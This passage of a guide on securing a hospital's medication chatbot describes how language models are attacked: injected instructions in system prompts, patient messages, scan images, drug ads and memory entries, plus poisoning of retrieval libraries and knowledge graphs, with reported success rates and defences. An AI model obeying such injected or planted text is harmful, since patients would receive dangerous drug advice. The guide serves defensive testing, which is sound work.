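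The next step is to run the scanner and ask the model the 3,000 questions. A pharmacist should decide in advance what counts as a dangerous answer to each question. Software can then sort the answers, and the pharmacist can review those it marks as dangerous or unclear, along with a random sample of the rest.

The hospital should put the same questions to two other models. The first should be the chatbot's base model, fine-tuned in the same way on data the hospital has already checked. Comparing the two sets of answers helps show whether other data from the supplier or developers changed the chatbot's answers. If the base model itself is poisoned, both versions may give the same wrong answer, so the second model should come from a different supplier.

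A cluster of dangerous answers about one drug or one patient group is stronger evidence of tampering than disagreement between models, which does not prove tampering on its own. In Yang and colleagues' study, models recommended the COVID-19 vaccine to between 8% and 100% of the same patients before any fine-tuning, depending on the model.

Goh and colleagues advise hospitals to escalate a model that fails a test rather than just reject it, because a failure after several passes may point to a sophisticated attack. The hospital should therefore keep the file and the test results, and should not download another copy and start again without reporting the failure.

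A model that passes should begin with a narrow task and few permissions. The invented hospital could limit its chatbot to questions about drug leaflets, give it no ability to change records and have a pharmacist approve each answer before the patient sees it. If a trigger appears in 25 of every 10,000 real questions, as in the earlier example, there is a 95% chance that it will appear at least once in the first 1,200. Reviewing those questions would take 40 hours at two minutes each. The review could reveal a trigger based on a patient feature that the testers overlooked, but not a secret phrase that the attacker has yet to use.

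## Testing whether prompts can turn the chatbot against its purpose

A model with no backdoor can still give dangerous advice if its input contains instructions to do so. The hospital therefore has to attack its own chatbot before release, using the system prompt and leaflet library it will run with in practice. The tests should imitate attacks by everyone who controls part of the input: the operator, anyone who handles messages on the way to the model, the patient, outsiders whose documents or images reach the model, and anyone who can plant an entry in its memory.

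### Why models follow instructions they should ignore

A language model receives the system prompt, the patient's question and the leaflet as one sequence and computes each next word from all of it, so it has no barrier between commands and data. Ordinary software can keep the two apart. If a patient types a database command into the surname field of a well-built form, the database stores it as text and does not run it. Markers show where each part of the model's input begins, and training makes the model give the operator's part more weight, but this is only a learned tendency and the right wording can overcome it.

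Medical text is full of instructions that the model should pass on, such as a leaflet's advice to take a tablet with food or a discharge letter's request for another blood test in a week. The model therefore can't ignore every instruction in a document, and has to work out from the meaning who should follow each one. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) concludes that prompt injection is probably a fundamental problem of these models and won't be easy to fix.

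### A dishonest operator

Models tend to obey whatever the system prompt contains because it is the proper place for instructions. Yang and colleagues, whose work on poisoned fine-tuning was described in an earlier section, also tested attacks through the system prompt. Their scenario was a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and adds a prompt that users never see. The table shows the share of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation before and after the researchers added a malicious instruction.

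| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.06% → 6.47% | 1.00% → 61.19% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 3.98% | 0.50% → 80.60% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.50% → 2.50% | 3.00% → 86.00% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 36.00% → 11.94% | 2.50% → 11.44% |

One added instruction did about as much damage to GPT-4o as fine-tuning it on harmful answers, and it required no training. PMC-Llama changed least on the drug pair, but only because it was bad at following instructions in general.

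These figures measure whether the models obey added instructions that openly state the wanted outcome, so the test didn't need to trick them. The choice of patient records also affects the results. The vaccine instruction worked less well on GPT-4 when the researchers switched from hospital notes to published case reports, which often describe treatment that has already ended and so leave the model less to say about possible complications.

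An operator might instead want the chatbot to promote a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in 12 models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship in every one. The exception it identifies is sponsored products that are themselves harmful, because educating users would not solve that problem. Most patients wouldn't know to make such a request, but a hospital that buys a finished chatbot could use it as a test. If asking for a neutral comparison changes which painkiller the chatbot recommends, someone should check the system prompt for instructions to favor a product.

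### Someone between the patient and the model

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rates of the medical experiments. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea or a patient with a tension headache, and chose an unsafe recommendation for each. These ranged from red ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

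Each conversation had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked for treatment, software added the attacker's text to the patient's message. In some scenarios, this text used the patient's details to make a weak treatment sound suitable. In the more dangerous ones, it included invented guidelines or research. The team ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack, which gave 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

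By the fourth turn, the models had made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made it in every attacked conversation. All six unsuccessful attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations (91.7%) for scenarios with extremely high harm and 42 of 45 (93.3%) for those with high harm. It has probably swapped the two figures, because its own list puts five scenarios, and therefore 45 conversations, in the extreme group. Three of the six failed attacks were on thalidomide, in the extreme group, and the other three were on opioids for coughs, in the high-harm group. Either way, the models gave the most dangerous recommendations almost as often as the milder ones.

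Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%). The rate was 86.1% for Gemini, 83.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 38.9% for Claude. This isn't surprising, because chatbot software normally resends the earlier conversation, including the attacker's text, to the model with every new message.

Lee and colleagues then tested larger models in October 2025, using only the thalidomide scenario. The attack worked in all five attempts each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the controls produced the recommendation. With so few attempts, a model that fails all five could still have a true failure rate of only about 50%.

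In this second test, code in the patient's web browser changed the message before it left the computer. To do this to a real patient, an attacker would need a malicious browser extension on that patient's device, or control of other software that carries the messages. The paper argues that prompt injection needs no privileged access, but this attack would require privileged access to the patient's messages, even though it requires none to the model.

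An attacker who can change a patient's messages in the browser can usually change the chatbot's answers on the screen too, so making the model more resistant to malicious prompts would offer little protection against them. The hospital could put the chatbot in its own app, where browser extensions don't run, although malware on the phone would remain a risk.

The results still show how easily an attacker's text can change these models' advice once it reaches them. But the tests put that text in the patient's message, and a model may give less weight to a document, so the results don't establish how often an instruction hidden in a leaflet would succeed.

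### The patient

When a patient manipulates the chatbot, the harm is mostly limited to their own conversation. In the test of Doctronic, for example, the tripled OxyContin dose stayed within the testers' session. That test is still important because it used a publicly available medical product, which none of the experiments in this section did.

The risk grows if the chatbot can request prescriptions, because a patient who wants opioids then has a reason to attack it. A user can also have the chatbot write false health information, then publish it with the hospital's name attached. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested whether seven models would write disinformation on request and found all of them substantially vulnerable.

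Patients can also keep trying after an attack fails. If 100 different attacks all fail in testing, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a patient who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital should record repeated attempts within an account, and testers should change their approach after each failure, as a real attacker would.

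### Instructions hidden in images

Patients often bring scans from other clinics, and the hospital cannot vouch for everyone who has handled the files. Clusmann and colleagues tested what happens when such an image contains written instructions to overlook a tumour. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three for each of six image types, including CT scans, endoscopy and photographs of skin. The text was easy to see in some versions and so faint or small in others that a person would probably miss it. The team also tried putting the instruction in the typed prompt or in the image before the one that showed the tumour.

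Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more tumours than they did without an attack.

| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Hiding the text made little difference to its effect on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate with faint text was 14%, lower than its rate without any attack, a sign of how much chance affects results in such small groups. Instructions in the preceding image also did less harm overall.

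Even before the attack, the best model missed one tumour in six, so none of the models was fit to read cancer images. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and a model that always reported a tumour would have achieved a perfect score.

### Drug advertisements

An advertisement in a model's input can change its answer even though the advertisement contains no command. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes how researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested this on 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Doctors wrote 33 clinical cases, and the models received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient and the treatment options were the same in both versions.

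The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. The study covered 258,559 answers. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of free-text answers, although they repeated its claims more often.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a French-language summary by a doctor, reports how results differed between companies for the model versions available in February 2026. The advertised drug gained more than 20 percentage points with the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 with OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations, the advertised drug went from 0% to 100% of choices. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure, each with a different model.

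The advertisements mostly shifted the models' choice between acceptable treatments, and did not clearly make them recommend unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer is medically sound will therefore miss the effect. A hospital can detect it by comparing how often the chatbot recommends each drug with and without the advertisement.

The 35% without advertising is also higher than the 25% expected from random choice among four drugs. Models can favour some commercial products even when the prompt does not promote them. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports on a study in which five models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. Without a control, a tester could easily mistake such a preference for manipulation.

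The researchers put one advertisement directly into the prompt and asked one question per conversation. They did not test specialised medical products, some of which carry advertising. EBSCO, which sells a competing reference tool, points out that OpenEvidence is free for doctors and earns its money from advertisements. An advertisement shown beside an answer can influence the doctor, but it influences the model only if the software also puts it in the model's input. A hospital should ask its supplier whether the software ever does this.

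### False details and persuasive wording

A prompt can be dangerous even without an attacker, such as when a patient misremembers a diagnosis or a doctor mistypes the name of a test. To test how models handle such errors, some of the researchers behind the advertisement study had earlier written 300 patient cases, each with one made-up detail. According to MedCity News (2025), the models accepted the invented terms and explained conditions and treatments that don't exist. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers call for tools that can spot doubtful input and respond with caution.

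How a false claim is presented also affects whether models accept it. HLTH (2026) reported that, in a later study with more than a million prompts, nine models often repeated a false recommendation that researchers had inserted into real discharge notes. But Live Science reported that models were less likely to accept the claim when it came with the kind of argument common online, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's endorsement. A test that uses only crude, pushy messages would therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

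The hospital should test malicious instructions, persuasion and honest mistakes separately, because they need different remedies. A filter that detects commands may catch an instruction to recommend a drug, but it will miss an advertisement or a mistyped diagnosis because neither contains a command. The chatbot should usually respond to a mistake by asking the patient a question, and testers should count that as a success.

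For example, testers could write three versions of one question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. One would contain a hidden instruction to call the combination safe, another a sales text for ibuprofen, and the third a patient's mistaken belief that warfarin is a vitamin. The chatbot should warn about bleeding in response to all three.

### Entries planted in memory

A brief attack can have lasting effects if it plants an entry in the chatbot's memory. Microsoft found companies doing this through summary buttons. A single click was enough to save an entry, which could affect later answers long after the user had forgotten the click.

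A saved preference for one drug company would be like an advertisement attached to every future question. The drug-advertisement study gives some idea of the possible effect, but it did not test memory, and a short note calling a source trustworthy may have less effect than a full advertisement.

If a chatbot has memory, testers can check it in two steps. They first try to save a harmless false preference through each route an outsider could use, such as a link, a document or a message. They then open a new conversation, ask a related question and see whether the answer changes. Recording both results shows whether the weakness lies in what the chatbot saves or in how it uses saved entries. Testers should also delete the entry and repeat the question, because a condensed copy may remain elsewhere.

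Web links and documents should never be able to write to memory. The chatbot can save what the patient says once the patient confirms it, and record the date and source of each entry. Patients should be able to see and delete the saved entries. For medicines and allergies, reading the current record each time is safer than using memory.

### Scoring a test against an unattacked control

"Attack success rate" means different things in these studies. Lee and colleagues counted every unsafe answer in the attacked conversations, including any the model would have given without the attack. Clusmann and colleagues subtracted the failures that occurred without an attack. Yang and colleagues counted how often the attack reversed an answer the model had previously given.

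The choice of measure can change which model looks worse. With the tumour images, the attack hid about 86% of the tumours that each model would otherwise have found. Yet the miss rate rose by 67 percentage points for GPT-4o and 51 for Reka Core, which makes GPT-4o appear more vulnerable. The rise was smaller for Reka Core because it already missed 41% of the tumours without the attack, so there were fewer left to hide.

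Controls matter most where a model already tends to make the mistake. At the sixth turn of Lee's opioid scenarios, half of the attacked conversations contained the unsafe recommendation, but so did 10 of the 36 controls (27.8%). The attack therefore raised the rate by about 22 percentage points.

Suppose the invented hospital writes 200 patient questions and runs each one twice, once with a hidden instruction in the leaflet and once without. Everything else stays the same, including the model version and its settings. A pharmacist then judges all the answers without knowing which came from attacked conversations.

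| | Attacked: safe | Attacked: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Control: safe** | 152 | 42 |
| **Control: unsafe** | 2 | 4 |

The chatbot gave 46 unsafe answers under attack (23%) and 6 without it (3%), a difference of 20 percentage points. Of the 194 questions it answered safely without the attack, 42 (21.6%) received unsafe answers under attack. The hospital should report all of these figures because none is sufficient alone.

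To check whether chance could explain the difference, the hospital can use McNemar's test, as Lee and colleagues did. It ignores the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. If the attack had no effect, the remaining 44 pairs should split about evenly between the two directions. With *b* pairs that became unsafe and *c* that became safe, the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (42 − 2)² / 44 ≈ 36.4

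A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this attack worked. The test assumes that the 200 questions are independent. Asking 10 questions 20 times each would also produce 200 pairs but far less evidence. Lee's 108 attacked conversations have this weakness because they came from only 12 scenarios.

The hospital also needs harmless test cases that look suspicious, such as a leaflet that tells patients to ignore an earlier edition. A chatbot that refuses every question about such a leaflet would pass the attack test but would not help patients who ask about it.

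### Defences and the evidence for them

Researchers have measured several defences that change the prompt or check the answer. None of them reliably stopped the attacks.

| Defence | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer ethically | Successful attacks fell from 64.8% to 27.8% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no significant benefit in three other models | Clusmann and colleagues |
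| A second model that looks for malicious content | Did not solve the problem in Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core | Clusmann and colleagues |
| Rewording the input | Attack success fell by an average of 33 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3.3 70B | Yang and colleagues |

Short safety reminders have a similar record. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that they helped 19 of 20 models and cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. That is worthwhile for a sentence or two of text, but about 60% of the harmful choices remained. An attacker can also add instructions that contradict the reminder, because both are part of the same input.

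Yang and colleagues consider it best practice to let users see every prompt. Showing the system prompt would clearly reveal a crude instruction to oppose vaccines, but few patients would read the text or recognise a subtle bias in it. A pharmacist should therefore read it for them. The hospital should keep every version, require a second person to approve each change, and automatically compare the text in use with the approved copy. If a supplier won't publish its prompt, the contract should at least let the hospital inspect it.

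The software can separate outside text from instructions by labelling leaflets, records and web pages as material to quote from, and it can keep advertisements out of the input. Clusmann and colleagues suggest enforcing a strict prompt structure but did not test it. Labels work only if the model follows them. In a stricter design, one model reads the document and passes only fixed fields, such as the drug, dose and warnings, to the model that talks to the patient. The fixed fields leave no place for a hidden command, although a false dose would still get through. Software can also search images for text and hold back any file that contains unexpected sentences.

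Lee and colleagues recommend checking both the chatbot's input and its output. They also warn that manipulated advice is hard to distinguish from ordinary advice, so they put preventing the injection first. Manipulated advice is harder to spot when it recommends ginseng than when it recommends thalidomide. A simple program that compares each recommendation with the patient's record and a drug database doesn't take instructions from the conversation, so it can block thalidomide in pregnancy whatever the prompt contains, but it won't prevent a biased choice between two suitable drugs.

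**Minimal permissions.** A prompt can't make a chatbot change a record if the chatbot has no permission to change records. The invented hospital's chatbot needs to read leaflets and perhaps the medication list of the patient who has logged in. It doesn't need access to other patients' records, outgoing email or the ability to write prescriptions. The surrounding software must enforce these limits, because an attack through the input could override a rule in the system prompt. This is the most dependable safeguard on the list because it works even when an attack goes unrecognised, but it can't prevent bad advice.

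If the hospital later allows the chatbot to propose changes, a clinician should approve each one before it takes effect. Approval offers limited protection, because physicians tested by Barrit and colleagues rarely noticed that a chatbot was steering them. The approval screen should show the old entry, the new entry and the text that prompted the change, but not the chatbot's argument for it. A clinician who sees that a warfarin dose would double because of a sentence in an uploaded file has a fair chance of catching the problem.

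The hospital should run its attack tests with all these defences switched on, then again with each one switched off in turn, to learn which ones help. For the invented chatbot, each of 200 questions would be asked four times: once with an attack through the system prompt, once through the patient's message, once through the leaflet, and once as a control. Reviewing the resulting 800 conversations at two minutes each would take about 27 hours.

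The tests need repeating whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone changes the system prompt. The injection experiments described here used models from 2025 or earlier, and the drug-advertisement study used versions from February 2026, so none covers the latest models. Newer models are not necessarily safer. In Yang's tests, Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4.

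## Controlling the documents the chatbot looks up

A leaflet that falsely calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin could change the invented hospital's answers the same afternoon, without any hidden instruction or retraining.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval takes four steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. It converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It does the same with the patient's question.
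3. It ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's and keeps the best few.
4. The model receives the question and those passages together and writes an answer.

A common measure of the match between a question *q* and a passage *d* is

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a closer match. It measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether the passage is true. A passage that describes ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin will score about as well as one that describes the combination as dangerous.

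Suppose the hospital's library holds 800 leaflets, which the software splits into 24,000 passages. The model receives the top five, the standard number in *GuardRAG* (2026), a study of retrieval defences. One false passage is 0.004% of the library but, if retrieved, a fifth of the passages the model receives. Adding a million accurate passages about other drugs would not help, because the search would never select them for this question. Some drugs have only one leaflet, so the library may contain nothing that contradicts a false statement about them.

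*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a non-medical experiment that changed a chatbot's answers about physics in this way, without retraining it. Experts spent about ten hours per field selecting fringe papers, then uploaded them to the library of a customised version of ChatGPT. A new user would have had no way to see that they had done so. The experts also added instructions on how to use the papers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the papers alone.

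### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created the bixonimania hoax to show students how information travels from the web into chatbots' answers. The made-up condition's symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May, both on Preprints.org, a server that posts studies before peer review.

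Osmanovic Thunström's team made the forgery obvious. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The papers credit a university that doesn't exist and a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The first paper's acknowledgements include thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy, and its results section includes the words "this entire paper is made up". Both papers also wrongly put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and the second reports skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

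Apart from the wavelengths, the first paper's abstract reads like any other, and the admission comes many paragraphs later. A search system that splits papers into passages could easily give a model only the abstract. It is not known whether that happened here, but a hospital can reduce the risk by attaching the document's title, source and any warning to every passage.

Smithsonian magazine, drawing on an investigation by the journal *Nature*, reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the fake disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said it was caused by excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, adds that Gemini advised people to see an ophthalmologist and that Perplexity, an AI search engine, told one user that 90,000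 people worldwide had the disease.

The article's headline also says that ChatGPT diagnosed thousands of people, but nothing in the article supports that. A viral post put the number at 40 million. The newsletter aicentral traced that figure to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. One sentence in the article described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited the second preprint. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* had asked about it. The *Retraction* notice (2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and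 records that the three researchers disagreed with it.

Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026 for fabricated content and has also taken down the other preprint. By then the second preprint had been online for 23 months. The journal article was retracted 16 months after publication.

ChatGPT's answers about the condition were still inconsistent in March 2026. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that it told *Nature* the condition was probably made up, then treated it as real a few days later. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

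### Live search or training?

A live search almost certainly supplied the chatbots' first answers in April 2024, initially from blog posts alone. Osmanovic Thunström planned the hoax around the Common Crawl web archive, and aicentral states that AI training pipelines took in the papers, but training is very unlikely to explain those first answers. The first blog post appeared no more than about six weeks before the end of April. The first preprint was online for only the last five days of the month, and the second did not exist yet. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and test it before release.

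Perplexity's figure also probably came from the team's own text. The first preprint claims that the disease affects 1 in 90,000 people, or 90,000 people in a world of 8.1 billion. Perplexity may have calculated that total or misread the rate.

The answers from 2026 are harder to explain, because two years is long enough for the papers to have entered training data. ChatGPT could have reversed its answer within days because it searched the web on one occasion and not on the other. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the Web so why don't they* describes chatbots as inconsistent about when they search. But random variation between answers could also explain the reversal.

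Some of the answers may not have depended on the planted text. A model asked what bixonimania is can make up a plausible condition to fit the word, as chatbots did with the invented terms in Mount Sinai's 300 patient cases. An answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that the planted text influenced the model.

Conversations in which the user never mentioned the disease's name are much better evidence, because a model can't guess an invented word. Osmanovic Thunström described one to Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She told the chatbot she had pink eyelids, and it suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. The planted text must have reached that chatbot somehow, but we can't tell from her account how often a real patient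 would have got that far.

With little extra work, the team could have added a control by inventing two similar diseases, publishing text about only one, and asking the same questions about both with web search switched on and off. Comparing the diseases would have shown the effect of publishing, and comparing the settings would have separated the effect of search from that of training. The team could also have repeated the questions after November 2024 to check Osmanovic Thunström's plausible but untested belief that the *Cureus* citation made chatbots more confident.

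### Planting false passages on purpose

A hospital can run a controlled version of the hoax on a private copy of its library. *GuardRAG*, which tests a filter that removes suspicious passages before the model answers, offers useful measures. It fetches ten passages instead of five, to allow for those the filter removes, and compares the filter with an unprotected system and three other defences. The tests use general questions, so the results don't show how well the filter would protect medication advice.

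Suppose the hospital writes 200 questions and plants one false passage for each. The search puts the false passage in the top five results for 160 questions, and 90 answers repeat the false claim. The attack success rate is 90/200, or 45%. Among the questions where the model received the false passage, it is 90/160, or 56%. The hospital needs both figures, because a better search might lower the first without making the model less likely to repeat the false passages it receives.

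It then applies a filter to the same 1,000 retrieved passages. If the filter removes 120 of the 160 false passages (75%) and 42 of the 840 genuine ones (5%), then at 10,000 questions a day and five passages each, it would discard about 2,500 genuine passages a day, including some with the bleeding warning the patient needed.

*GuardRAG* counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. This test works for questions with one-word answers. In medicine, it would also count a reply that quotes a false claim and rejects it, so a pharmacist should judge the replies instead.

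People who read the documents one by one may do no better than a filter. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve both images and text, kept its planted texts below 1% of the collection in its main experiments. In a separate check, two doctoral candidates in medicine looked for false texts among 200. The study scored them with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

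F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The two reviewers averaged 0.49 out of a possible 1 when 20 of the texts were false and 0.09 when only two were. The rarity of false texts could by itself explain this drop, which the study takes as a sign of how well they blend in. A reviewer who caught 85% of the false texts and wrongly flagged 18% of the genuine ones in both cases would also score 0.49 and 0.09. In the second case, that reviewer would flag about 37 texts to find fewer than two false ones. Two reviewers are too few for a firm estimate, but the hospital should not expect staff to spot a false leaflet by reading it for plausibility.

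### False claims in patients' records

A chatbot that reads patients' records is also retrieving documents, and no librarian controls those records. The study of false recommendations in discharge notes, mentioned in the previous section, is relevant to this risk. Researchers at Mount Sinai published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians.

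Reports of the study differ on its size. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, and the news report cited earlier used these figures. A commentary on the published paper, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* also gives 20 models and over three million queries, so the larger figures are almost certainly right for the paper.

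One altered discharge summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. According to the commentary, models were especially vulnerable to claims in an authoritative tone. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models were less likely to accept a false claim when it explicitly cited a senior doctor's endorsement, because a discharge summary states its recommendations without arguing for them, in the same style as thousands of accurate notes.

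GPT-4o was the least susceptible model, and models fine-tuned for medicine were consistently more susceptible than general ones. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* notes that larger models tended to do better, with exceptions. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model sold as medical will handle the hospital's records more reliably.

The researchers put the claims directly into the prompt, so the study measures only the last step of retrieval, in which the model uses the text it is given. It did not examine harm to patients. But it supports a rule for the invented hospital that the chatbot can use a patient's record to find out which drugs the patient takes, while its advice about those drugs should come from the leaflets. If the record and the leaflets conflict, the chatbot should send the patient to a pharmacist.

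### Reference databases need the same protection

The hospital may also use a knowledge graph, for instance to screen the chatbot's answers. Software often builds these graphs by reading medical papers and recording a link wherever a paper connects a drug to a disease. Other software then uses all the links to rank drugs by relevance to a disease.

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the Yang team that poisoned medical models through fine-tuning) tested how far one false paper could distort such a ranking. Their graph drew on 3,818,528 papers and covered 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. Adding one false link directly to the graph raised the share of promoted drugs in the top ten for the target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%. When they instead added one abstract written by a language model, 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs moved from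 the top 1,000 into the top ten.

One abstract among nearly four million can do this for much the same reason that one passage can change a chatbot's answer. Most drugs have no direct link to most diseases, so a false link has little competition. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, probably because the graph has fewer links for them.

Among the defences the team tested, a strict filter for suspicious links greatly reduced the effect, though it also excludes more links overall. A detector based on GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the malicious papers even at its stringent setting. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. Larger and more varied graphs resisted poisoning better, but the most complex one, with 120,000 entries, was still easy to poison when the filter was lenient.

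These results concern graphs that software updates automatically and uses to suggest possible treatments. A drug interaction database that pharmacists edit by hand is harder to tamper with, and a high ranking in a research tool doesn't mean a drug will be prescribed. The experiment didn't test whether a preprint server or journal would have accepted the abstracts.

Still, if the graph used to check answers is poisoned, a poisoned answer could pass the check. The hospital should ask the graph's supplier whether it adds links based on preprints and whether it records the papers behind each link. For high-risk drugs, a new link should require two unrelated papers and a pharmacist's approval. The graph should also come from different sources than the leaflets, or one false document could corrupt both the answer and the check.

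### Running the leaflet library

The hospital should name one pharmacist as the library's owner and a deputy to cover absences. The owner keeps a short list of approved sources and, wherever possible, takes leaflets from the drug regulator's website rather than from a manufacturer's email. In the earlier example of a marketing manager who plays down a bleeding risk, the owner would find the change on the first day by comparing the file with the regulator's approved text.

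For every change, a log should record who uploaded the file, who approved it, where it came from, its date and its checksum. The library should also keep the old version, and software should show the approver how the new one differs. Deleted sentences matter most, because someone who reads only the new leaflet can't see that a warning has been removed. If each of the 800 leaflets changes once a year, the approver will see about three changes per working day, which will take about half an hour at ten minutes each.

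Every leaflet needs a review date, and software should check daily whether the regulator has published a newer version. If the library also holds journal articles, the owner should check them weekly against a list of retractions. A weekly check would have removed the *Cureus* article within seven days of its retraction, but would not have caught it in the 16 months before. A copy downloaded before 30 March 2026 carries no warning, so the software has to look up its current status online.

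When the owner removes a document, someone must also delete its passages from the search index and clear any stored answers that used it. They can quickly test the removal by asking the chatbot a question that only the deleted document could answer.

The chatbot should answer questions about dangerous combinations, doses and use in pregnancy only if two independent sources agree. Sources are independent only if their information has separate origins. By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could have returned blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, all of which went back to one team. The hospital might pair the leaflet with an interaction database from another organisation. It can also limit the search to one or two passages per document, so one false leaflet can't fill all five places.

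The chatbot should show the patient the title, date and exact passage of the leaflet behind each answer. This helps a careful reader notice when the leaflet is out of date or the answer misstates it. It gives little protection against a forged leaflet, because a citation to a false document looks as credible as any other. The hospital should store the same details with every answer so that it can find everyone who received advice from a leaflet later found to be false.

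### What a closed library costs

A closed library would have kept bixonimania out, provided nobody had added the preprints. However, it also gives the chatbot less information to draw on, and new warnings may be added late.

Suppose 8% of the 10,000 daily questions concern a product with no leaflet, such as a herbal remedy. If the chatbot declines to answer, 800 questions a day go unanswered, and some patients will turn to a chatbot that searches the open web. If it answers anyway, it relies on what the model learned in training, which the library's controls don't cover. Declining is safer, but the hospital should refer those patients to a pharmacist and use the list of unanswered questions to decide which documents to add.

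Delay is easier to fix. If staff updated the library once a month, a new warning about ibuprofen would take 15 days on average to be added. At 300 ibuprofen questions a day, the chatbot would give about 4,500 answers without the warning. Daily checks and same-day approval would reduce that to a few hundred at most.

The hospital could also let the chatbot search a few approved websites, such as those of the drug regulator and the national health service. This adds coverage and speed without opening the system to the rest of the web. The software should run the search for every question, because the model may skip it if given the choice. The hospital should still be careful with approved sites that host public comments or link to outside pages.

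A closed library with daily updates is the better choice for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, because regulators publish most of what patients need to know. It would leave out too much for specialists who ask about last month's trials. A chatbot for them could search the wider literature but exclude preprints by default and warn the reader when an answer rests on a single paper. There may be only one paper on a new or rare drug, so a clinician should read it before acting on the answer.

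## Monitoring the chatbot's answers in daily use

The invented hospital's chatbot has passed its tests and now answers 10,000 questions a day. Someone may still upload a false leaflet or edit the system prompt, and a patient may trigger a backdoor that the testers missed. The hospital can look for these problems by checking individual answers and tracking how the chatbot's advice changes over time.

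### Checking each answer against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues, who poisoned models with false medical articles, also built a screen to catch those models' harmful output. It works in four steps:

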